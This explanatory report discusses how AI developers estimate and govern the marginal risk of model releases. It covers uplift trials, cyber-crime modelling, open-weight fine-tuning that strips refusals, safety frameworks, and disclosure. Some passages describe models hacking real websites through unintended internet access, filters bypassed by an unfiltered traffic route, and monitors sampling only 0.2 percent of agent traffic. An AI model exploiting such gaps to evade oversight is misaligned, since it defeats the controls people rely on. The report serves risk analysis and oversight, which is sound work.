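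The most useful result for estimating marginal risk may be from the one task suite that showed no uplift. In a long virology exercise, people with models scored 53 percent and people without them scored 58 percent, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that explained the method, and they suspect that this removed most of what a model could have added. Some refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected the exercise, so it isn't a clean test. Still, it shows how much an uplift figure can depend on the materials the comparison group has.

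Language models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice might gain more than the trial found. Nearly 90 percent of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. That is a bad result for the developers, although the participants were answering test questions and not trying to hurt anyone.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a physical laboratory with language models or with the internet alone. The tasks, carried out between June and August 2025, together resembled part of the work of making a virus. In the group with models, 5.2 percent completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

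That is about four people against five, so the trial could only have detected a very large effect on completion. But the group with the models did better in four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant amount, and a further analysis suggested that its members were more likely to get through the intermediate steps.

The two trials suggest that a lack of hands-on skill held novices back even when 2025 models supplied the knowledge. A newer model that is better at helping people correct laboratory mistakes could give a different result.

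### SaferAI's models of cyber crime

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI tried to quantify the risk from whole attacks. They modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They divided each attack into steps and asked for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before, for the reason shown in the invoice example.

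The researchers first estimated a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help, using mainly incident data that was two or three years old. They then asked how each input would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking tests.

Nine security experts each gave about 50 estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, and revised them after a discussion. Because this was slow and expensive, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different experts, for the other eight scenarios. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew a value for every input from an expert's stated range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible yearly losses. Each repetition used values from only one expert, so it didn't mix one expert's pessimism with another's optimism.

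AI from late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. Across the scenarios, it sometimes increased the number of attackers, sometimes their chance of success and sometimes the damage they caused. So a developer that tests only whether a model makes an attack more likely to succeed could miss much of the added harm.

The exact figures deserve little trust, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on them. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. On the one scenario that both groups assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its quantities were as much as 70 percent lower. The humans' estimates of the rise in total risk were sometimes more than ten times Claude's. Eight of the nine results come from Claude, whose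 estimates were much lower than the humans' in this only direct comparison. The finding that AI reduced risk in two scenarios is also doubtful, partly because Claude gave narrower ranges than the baseline data did.

The figures compare the AI of late 2025 with a world without useful AI, so they don't show how much harm one more release would add. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full use of the model's abilities. They suggest multiplying the figures by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. The 90 percent figure in the invoice example serves the same purpose.

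Even rough numbers are easier to check and dispute than words such as "significant". If a threat model predicts that losses will rise tenfold and the next year's crime figures barely change, anyone can see that the prediction was wrong. An expert who thinks the estimate is too high can point to the input they disagree with.

### Help for defenders

Murray and colleagues left out how defenders would respond to AI because they thought attackers would probably adopt it faster. That may be right for the first months after a release, but a complete estimate has to include defence, because defenders can use the same model to make attacks less likely to succeed.

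Suppose companies in the invoice example use the new model to check suspicious correspondence, and this lowers the third probability from 0.2 to 0.15. The release then adds 2.5 frauds a year instead of 4. If the checks lower the probability to 0.05, 1.5 frauds succeed in a year instead of the original 2, so the release reduces harm.

Kapoor and colleagues were fairly optimistic about defence in cybersecurity. Language models had already helped a widely used tool test more code for flaws, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do. James Zhang is more doubtful. A defender has to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one that works, and organisations may not trust unreliable AI tools with their most important systems. He cites an early survey in which experts leaned towards attackers having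 the advantage, at least in the short term.

Both arguments can be right about different targets. A large software company can search its code with a new model and send out a fix within days. A small hospital that is slow to install the fix may be worse off, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw it repairs. An estimate of harm based on the best-prepared defenders will therefore be too low for everyone else.

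A developer should count only the defensive help that this particular release makes possible. If security teams can already use the model through a hosted service, publishing the weights adds less to defence than the model's abilities suggest. Open weights offer some benefits that a hosted service usually can't. The forum post *when is it important that open weight models aren't released* argues that they reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because safety researchers outside the companies can retrain the models and study their inner workings, and because the public learns what AI can do. The post acknowledges that the size of this benefit is difficult to estimate.

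Other benefits, such as new products or cheaper science, don't reduce the harm under study, so they shouldn't go into the calculation of marginal risk. They matter to the decision to release, but Kapoor and colleagues say their method provides no way to weigh them against the danger.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

For example, marginal risk influenced OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025. Attackers could retrain this open-weight model, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained copies of it to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). OpenAI didn't release these copies.

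OpenAI considered an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring the model up to OpenAI's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

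OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model stayed below the threshold in both biology and hacking. It did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. It was generally the most capable open model in biology, though on most tests an existing open model came close to the ordinary version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities".

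This was much better than a bare claim of safety, but OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models in the same way, so it compared its own model's worst case with something less than the rivals' worst case. That probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what a determined person might get out of it, but OpenAI could still withdraw o3.

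Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI judged itself against a changing standard, using its own rules and without outside oversight. SecureBio ran some of the tests, but OpenAI decided what the results meant. The article adds that within weeks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Attackers could use those models instead, so OpenAI's caution could have had only a limited effect on the total risk.

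More than a year later, most evaluations of open-weight models still don't systematically compare them with what is already available, according to Tse and colleagues. They also warn that a comparison on release day can't settle how much harm will follow, because other people may retrain the model later. They propose basing the amount of testing on how the model compares with the best closed models. A release that is ahead of them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one that is well behind would get simpler checks.

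Giving only the simpler checks to models "well behind" the best closed models would direct effort to the releases that make the most difference. But being well behind is only reassuring if the best closed models are not very dangerous, or if their developers can prevent their misuse. As the best models improve, a model that gets only the simpler checks could be more dangerous than one that needed a full audit two years earlier.

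### A baseline that keeps rising

Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each makes invoice fraud 10 percent more successful than the one before. Every developer can truthfully report a small addition. After ten releases, though, the original 2 frauds a year have become 5.2, and after twenty they would be more than 13.

Many people have made this objection. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to justify open-weight releases by comparing them with earlier ones, because nobody can take the earlier ones back. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, acknowledges the danger of "risk creep". *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a developer can make each step look smaller just by releasing more often.

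*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen developers that had published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to competitors' models in some way when judging their own risk. OpenAI's policy allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. The company promised to do so only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, to announce the change, and to remain more protective than the rival.

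The case for this kind of comparison is that it correctly describes what one developer can change. If criminals already have an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody, and the public loses whatever good its release would have done.

Williams and colleagues accept the logic but show that it depends on several assumptions. Criminals have to know that the rival's model can help them and be able to switch to it easily, which they may not be if they lack the skill to run an open-weight model. The two models also mustn't be more useful together than separately. And the developer has to be right about the abilities and safeguards of the rival's model, when it struggles to measure those of its own. The argument fails more directly for accidents, because if one model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second with the same fault exposes more patients to it.

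A commenter on the LessWrong post used a calculation to defend thinking at the margin. Suppose that each of several developers has an 80 percent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, that the first such AI decides the outcome, and that it has a 10 percent chance of being safe. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4 percent. A third raises it to 89.3 percent. The post had suggested that each developer's share would be roughly the total divided by the number of developers, but conceded that this was too simple. The example also supports the post's main complaint, because a contribution of under 3 percentage points sounds modest even when the total risk is nearly 90 percent.

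Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. This raises the standard as trains get safer, but the same comparison lowers it for AI when a more dangerous model is released, because the next dangerous model then looks more acceptable. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

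A fixed baseline, such as the technology available in 2023, would show the accumulated increase in risk. The Frontier Model Forum worries that it could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on. This is a real drawback, but it arises only if the developer uses the fixed baseline alone. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently say which kind of baseline they use, and recommends that they make it clear.

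They could easily report both. In the last row of the invoice table, the release adds about 0 frauds compared with the rival's model and 4 compared with the world before either model. The developer can use the first number to judge whether withholding its model would help, while everyone else can use the second to see how much worse the problem has become and whether it has passed the limit the developer set as its risk tolerance. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that marginal risk is safe to rely on only if such a limit exists. It also notes that better defences could keep the added risk low even while models improve. In the example, if banks halved the fraudsters' chance of collecting the money, the yearly total would fall from 6 frauds to 3, whichever model the fraudsters used.

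## Turning the analysis into a release decision and keeping it current

A developer might estimate that releasing a model would add four invoice frauds a year. To decide whether to release it, the developer also needs to have said beforehand how many added frauds it would accept, what it will do if the estimate exceeds that number, and who makes the decision.

### From a risk tolerance to a rule

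In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI describes a way to connect these answers. A company first states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses a key risk indicator, which is a proxy for the level of danger, such as a score on a hacking test. It pairs this with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks that a filter stops. When the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a matching level. If the company can't meet that requirement, it pauses development or release until it can.

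Suppose the developer in the invoice example will accept one added fraud a year, with a loss of about $50,000. At the baseline, 10 percent of the fraudsters' messages get a reply and 2 frauds succeed. A model that raised the reply rate to 15 percent would bring the total to 3, so safeguards become necessary at 15 percent. The developer's model raises the rate to 30 percent and adds 4 frauds. To cut the added frauds from 4 to 1, the safeguards have to deny help in at least 75 percent of attempts.

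| Part of the rule | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | At most 1 added fraud a year, costing about $50,000 |
| Sign of danger | In a realistic test, more than 12 percent of messages written with the model get a reply |
| Required safeguards | Testers playing fraudsters fail to get help in at least 90 percent of attempts |
| Residual risk | 2.4 frauds a year, of which the release adds 0.4 |
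| Decision-maker | One named executive, who signs the estimate and can refuse the release |
| Findings that stop or reverse the release | The denial rate drops below 75 percent, or the number of attempts rises sharply |

The developer uses stricter figures than the arithmetic requires, 12 and 90 percent instead of 15 and 75, because its tests may miss something. SaferAI recommends such margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

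The number of attempts is in the last row because no filter can compensate for a large rise in attempts. If the release attracted enough newcomers to double the attempts to 4,000, then 4 frauds a year would succeed even if the model refused every request. That is 2 more than the baseline and twice what the developer said it would accept.

### What SaferAI found in the developers' policies

All twelve developers scored below 25 percent for defining a risk tolerance, so none came close to a usable statement of both probability and severity. SaferAI argues that a developer without a stated tolerance still has one, which is whatever risk its safeguards leave, but outsiders can't examine it or notice when it loosens.

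The thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The test OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, "meaningful" help for novices, has the same weakness. Two careful people could read the policy correctly and still disagree about whether the novices' gains in the biology trial count as meaningful uplift.

Most developers were just as vague about what would follow. They wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and didn't make clear who had the final say. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0 percent, though Anthropic scored 75 percent. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal auditors. These gaps are the easiest to close, because other industries have appointed risk executives and internal auditors for decades, whereas nobody yet has a reliable way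 to measure the probability of an AI catastrophe.

### The current rules at four developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, relies more on argument than on measurement. It matches each danger with a set of protections. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose, limits on who can be exempt from them, continual testing, and security against theft. The company then assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it, but it sets no numerical limit on how much risk is acceptable.

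Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. After approving the risk report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. Both bodies must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version of the policy as current on 2 December.

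An earlier version of Anthropic's policy was firmer. The company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker.

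OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has named levels of ability, including High and, above it, Critical. A Critical rating puts conditions on a release without ruling it out. In cybersecurity, the rating means that a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, cites preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, and *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra was the first model to get this rating, and OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards.

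Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that the company's new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing costs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation. OpenAI was still working on the rules. The change would move the decision to long before release, which makes sense after an incident in which a model caused trouble during testing.

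Meta's hacking rule, rewritten in April 2026, is the closest of the four to a proper risk indicator. It has a numerical cut-off for the simpler exercises and an equally useful cautious default that applies until Meta finishes the harder tests. Google DeepMind's hacking threshold, as it stood in April, is harder to apply because it refers to well-resourced states without specifying a budget or staff for testers to imitate.

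### The case for discretion

Anthropic argues for flexibility mainly because total risk depends on every developer. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on without them, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for. It also argues that nobody can specify the right tests and controls far in advance, since it found its own lists of required controls for future models too rigid.

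The person who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy expected some readers to be upset, and wrote about it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They said Anthropic could always revise its policy, but accepted that the company had given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". GovAI thinks it is better on balance to be honest about such constraints than to retain promises the company won't follow. But it also worries that other developers will use the change to justify weakening their own commitments.

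Critics reply that rules are written for the very moments when following them is inconvenient. thezvi expects Anthropic, or any other leading developer, to rewrite or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to act if a model stays below the threshold but is obviously dangerous. He doesn't want thresholds to be impossible to relax, because developers would then never dare to write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule while a decision is pending, and he wants companies to accept real sacrifices even when they think the rule is wrong in a particular case.

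The collective problem explains why a developer might refuse to promise to stop alone, but not why it would set vague thresholds. Anthropic could say what level of risk it considers too high and still reserve the right to continue if its competitors do. Readers would then know when it was using that right.

Discretion can also lead to more caution than the rules require. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. Anthropic's policy lets it do this in any circumstances, but a reader of the policy couldn't have predicted when it would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wants laws that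 require risk assessments and testing, and limits on how fast AI can be used to improve itself. Laws that covered every frontier developer would remove much of the argument for letting each one use its own judgement.

### When tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability

A threshold is useful only while someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". To rule it out, the company had to rely on more subjective judgements than it would have liked.

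Anthropic's response was sensible. Under the policy of the time, it had to write a case for any model that crossed the threshold, identifying the main risks from misaligned behaviour and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage report for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It therefore did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, without having to settle whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

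Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current threshold is much higher. It is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progresses at twice its earlier pace for reasons that probably include automation. No entry-level threshold remains, although Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that an earlier or more easily measured one might be sensible. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but it removed a warning threshold just as it was becoming hard to rule out that models had reached it.

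The new threshold has been hard to apply too. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but other obstacles kept the overall pace from rising. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

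On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the research is heading. The announcement also counts against the suspicion that Anthropic will always redefine a threshold to avoid reaching it.

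When tests can no longer rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, a decision rule can treat the threshold as reached. OpenAI did something close to this when it slowed Astra's release before confirming the Critical rating. Such a rule will sometimes delay a harmless model, but it gives the developer more reason to build better tests than a rule that counts uncertainty in favour of release.

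### Eleven months without biological filters

A threat model can also become wrong while the language model stays the same. Anthropic uses classifiers, filters that read requests and answers, to block help with biological weapons. In August 2026 it disclosed that these classifiers had not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with this protection, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

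In its February rating for known weapons, Anthropic assumed that its filters stood between its models and the outsiders who might misuse them. That assumption failed because one large group of outsiders reached the models by another route. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's analysis. Anthropic thinks someone seeking a weapon could probably have been hired.

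The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging. As a result, nobody received a record of the requests the classifiers would have flagged. Anyone looking at the logs would have seen no suspicious requests from contractors, just as if the contractors had made none.

The Next Web doesn't report what first exposed the gap. (In a separate incident, Anthropic learned in April that contractors had obtained an access key through a flaw in a vendor's platform.) To find out whether anyone had used the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read the contractors' side of the conversations. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them and authorised testers 378, which left 62. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the guide for security professionals, the company found no evidence of worrying misuse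 in those 62. It also argued that getting serious help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks, which a search of this size should have a fair chance of catching.

Anthropic nevertheless changed its February rating from very low to low. This was the right correction, because the rating describes how likely harm was, and the missing barrier made harm more likely even if no misuse is known. thezvi takes the correction as a sign that other ratings may contain similar mistakes.

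In the invoice example, the filter denies help in 90 percent of the attempts that reach it. If a fifth of attempts arrive by a route without the filter, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. That is below the 75 percent the developer needs, and the release now adds 1.12 frauds a year, even though every test of the filter still gives 90 percent. A control indicator should therefore measure the share of traffic that passes through a safeguard as well as the safeguard's performance. As a simple daily check, the developer can use every route to send a harmless test request that the filter should block, then confirm that the filter blocks it and that a record appears.

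Monitoring can have the same weakness. The security guide reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all took place in one category of internal traffic, and that the company checked 0.2 percent of that category. If a model takes ten suspicious actions there, and the monitor samples each independently, the chance that it checks at least one is 1 − 0.998<sup>10</sup>, or about 2 percent.

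### Events that should reopen the analysis

A fixed timetable is useful mainly as a backstop. Anthropic once repeated its main tests every three months, then extended the interval to six because the shorter one pushed staff to put frequency ahead of quality. The current policy also requires new analyses after certain events. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Each risk report must also cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one.

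New models are only one reason to look again. A developer should also reopen the analysis when:

- a safeguard fails, or turns out to cover less than the analysis assumed;
- a new group of people or a new tool gets access to the model;
- someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities or get past its filters;
- real misuse follows steps that the scenarios leave out;
- a similar system causes an incident at another company.

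The last of these has already mattered. thezvi recounts that in one of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after the trouble at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to do a large review of its past tests.

Records of misuse can change which step of a scenario deserves attention. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. It finds that attackers working faster and more widely at every stage with fewer resources pose a greater risk than AI's ability to write exploits, which worries many commentators. A developer that tests only exploit writing would therefore have to revise its scenarios.

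Incidents also show how much a rating depends on confidence in the analysis. In August, Anthropic thought its arguments on misalignment probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain of them. thezvi would have leaned towards "medium". The ratings have no numerical definitions, so calculation can't settle the disagreement, but changing a rating as surprises accumulate is better than waiting for proof of which argument was wrong.

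### What a developer can change after release

With a hosted model, a developer can act on almost any of these findings. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic, after its incidents, extended its monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to safer practices. It is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, because an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests can be detected only by examining them together, though customers who chose Anthropic because it didn't keep their data may object.

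Even a hosted release isn't fully reversible. Closing an account doesn't erase what its owner has learned, and competitors can train their own models on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic considers a distillation attempt successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in areas such as coding, hacking or biology. It now paraphrases some of its models' working notes to make copying harder, but describes the defence as "not yet highly robust". A model copied this way doesn't include the original developer's filters.

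After an open-weight release, the developer can publish a safer version, warn the people most at risk, help them build defences, and change its plans for the next model. A finding that would lead it to withdraw a hosted model can only inform its next open release, so it has to look for such findings before it publishes the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In the invoice example, open weights would reduce the denial rate to zero, and the release would add 4 frauds a year, four times the stated tolerance. Under its own rule, the developer could host that model but could not publish its weights.

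## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

After deciding on a release, a developer has to choose how much of its reasoning to publish. In the invoice example, the analysis contains the developer's risk tolerance, its estimate of added frauds, the filter's denial rate, and a note that a fifth of requests reach the model by a route without the filter. Outsiders need the first three to judge the decision. They would want the note too, because it changes the conclusion. But until the developer closes that route, publishing the note would show fraudsters how to avoid the filter.

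### What outsiders gain from detail

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers may still have to trust that an investigator isn't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust the investigator's judgement on hard scientific questions.

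She expects companies to learn from each other this way. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they share them mainly through public documents. Researchers at AI companies read their rivals' system cards and risk reports for help with practical problems such as monitoring, but she finds that these documents usually lack the detail needed to copy a method and test whether it works.

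Publication also lets scientists outside AI companies help judge the risks. A catastrophe would hurt them as much as anyone, and they gain much less from moving fast than the companies' employees do, so Cotra thinks they would strike a different balance between safety and speed. Publication also lets others check the investigators' work. If an evaluator examines a company and releases only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it did a good job or was too friendly to the company.

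Publishing details helps outsiders find mistakes. In a small case from April 2026, readers of Anthropic's newly rewritten policy noticed that its threshold for automated research could mean either that AI had doubled researchers' productivity or that it had doubled the pace of progress in AI. Doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic corrected the wording within weeks. If it had promised only to act when research sped up "dramatically", readers would have had no specific threshold to check.

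Outsiders can check only what a company knows and writes down. Even full disclosure would not have revealed Anthropic's eleven months without biological filters while its own staff were unaware of the gap.

Cotra's argument is also strongest for the risk she writes about. Evidence on whether models deceive their developers is mostly useful to scientists, but a detailed account of how a model helped someone with a pathogen could also be useful to people who want to cause harm. Cotra accepts some limits even on her own subject. METR's report on the intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, explained its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and the code.

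### Three reasons to withhold

Developers withhold parts of a threat model because the information is hazardous, because it would expose a weak safeguard, or because it is a trade secret. They often give these reasons in a single sentence at the front of a report. Separating them is useful because they justify removing different material for different lengths of time.

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. A weapons scenario can be hazardous even if every fact in it is already public, because the developer's experts have identified the step where most attempts fail and explained how someone could get past it. That is a good reason to remove the technical content of the steps, the questions in a weapons test and the model's best answers. The hazard can last for decades, so these redactions may have to be permanent. It does little to justify removing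 the type of attacker, the harm, the number of people tested or their scores. An attacker may learn from a high score which model to try, but could also find that out by trying the model.

Details of safeguards can help an attacker evade them. If a company checks 0.2 percent of one category of traffic, as Anthropic did, that figure is useful to anyone hoping to go unnoticed there. This could include a later model, since developers train models on text from the internet. This risk justifies withholding a detail only until the developer fixes the weakness, so the redaction should come with a date for reviewing it. The risk can justify withholding the exact wording that gets past a filter, but the public still needs to know what share of attacks get past it.

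How much detail a developer gives about a safeguard matters more than whether it mentions the safeguard at all. In October 2024, Anthropic published a long list of planned security controls but kept the descriptions general to avoid weakening the controls. The list still mentioned decoys, including fake model weights. Announcing decoys may even improve security, because a thief who knows about them can't be sure that the stolen weights are real.

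A company can usually withhold trade secrets such as training methods, model size and costs without damaging its analysis of a weapons scenario, because they seldom determine whether the scenario is plausible. Leaving out training methods is more of a problem when analysing sabotage by the model, because how the company trained the model bears directly on whether it could have picked up dangerous goals. Reviewers should be most sceptical of redactions made on commercial grounds, because a company profits from calling information secret but not from hiding a recipe for a pathogen.

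### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Security researchers have long published the flaws they find, and several people who released text generators in 2019 borrowed their arguments for doing so. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned against assuming that these arguments hold for AI. They described what determines whether a particular disclosure helps attackers or defenders more.

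How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other, and on whether they could use it. Shevlane and Dafoe say those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to find it alone. Suppose the invoice developer publishes its finding that most frauds fail when a bank freezes the receiving account. An established gang already knows this. The three beginners have no way to get a better account, so the finding helps them little. A group that has contacts in money laundering but has never tried invoice fraud might avoid several failed attempts.

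Who benefits from a release depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight helps experts who were close to having it themselves. Code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and trained weights help people who couldn't pay for the training.

How much disclosure helps defenders also depends on whether they can use the information and whether they already knew it. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people will work on a solution after the disclosure, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Disclosing software flaws traditionally worked well by all of these criteria. A programmer could often write a patch within weeks, the patch removed the flaw completely, and computers installed it over the internet.

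Physical locks are much harder to fix after a flaw is published. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, lock by lock. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI are more like flaws in locks than flaws in software, which are easier to fix, because these misuses exploit ordinary habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Detecting fake voices might mean monitoring private calls, and would sometimes flag real voices as fake. Publishing a detector can also help people evade detection. When the Grover team used its detector to screen Grover's articles, the ones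 that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

Even for software, the old case for disclosure is weaker now, because it assumed that fixes arrive quickly. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had told software maintainers about 5,087 flaws its models had found, and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12 percent. Some of the reports were recent, and more than 3,000 were sent without an independent check, so the share of real flaws with a patch is probably higher. Publishing a fix also carries a risk. In the company's tests, Claude Mythos Preview wrote working attacks from just a flaw's public identifier and the change that repaired it, work that used to take a skilled person days or weeks.

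Models themselves are even harder to repair. Zingg and colleagues find that inexpensive methods, such as training a model to forget something or to refuse more often, fail against attackers. A robust repair would probably mean retraining the model. So a developer that learns of a new way around its model's refusals can improve the filter on a hosted model and then publish the details. With open weights, the details stay useful to attackers for as long as people use that version.

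Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is another form of the objection to a rising baseline.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. That doesn't settle what to do with a threat model. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of openness, such as holding a laboratory to account, so a developer still has to weigh everything on Cotra's list against the loss of security. Much of a threat model also doesn't help attackers. For example, knowing who signs the risk estimate or how many frauds the developer will accept doesn't make fraud easier to commit. The framework works best when a developer applies it to one part of the document at a time.

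### What developers disclose now

Meta leaves the full steps out of its published scenarios, explaining that it is weighing transparency against security. That is a fair reason to withhold the steps in the weapons scenarios, but it is less convincing for the corporate break-in. Security companies have described the stages of such attacks for years, and Meta could follow their outline without revealing any technique.

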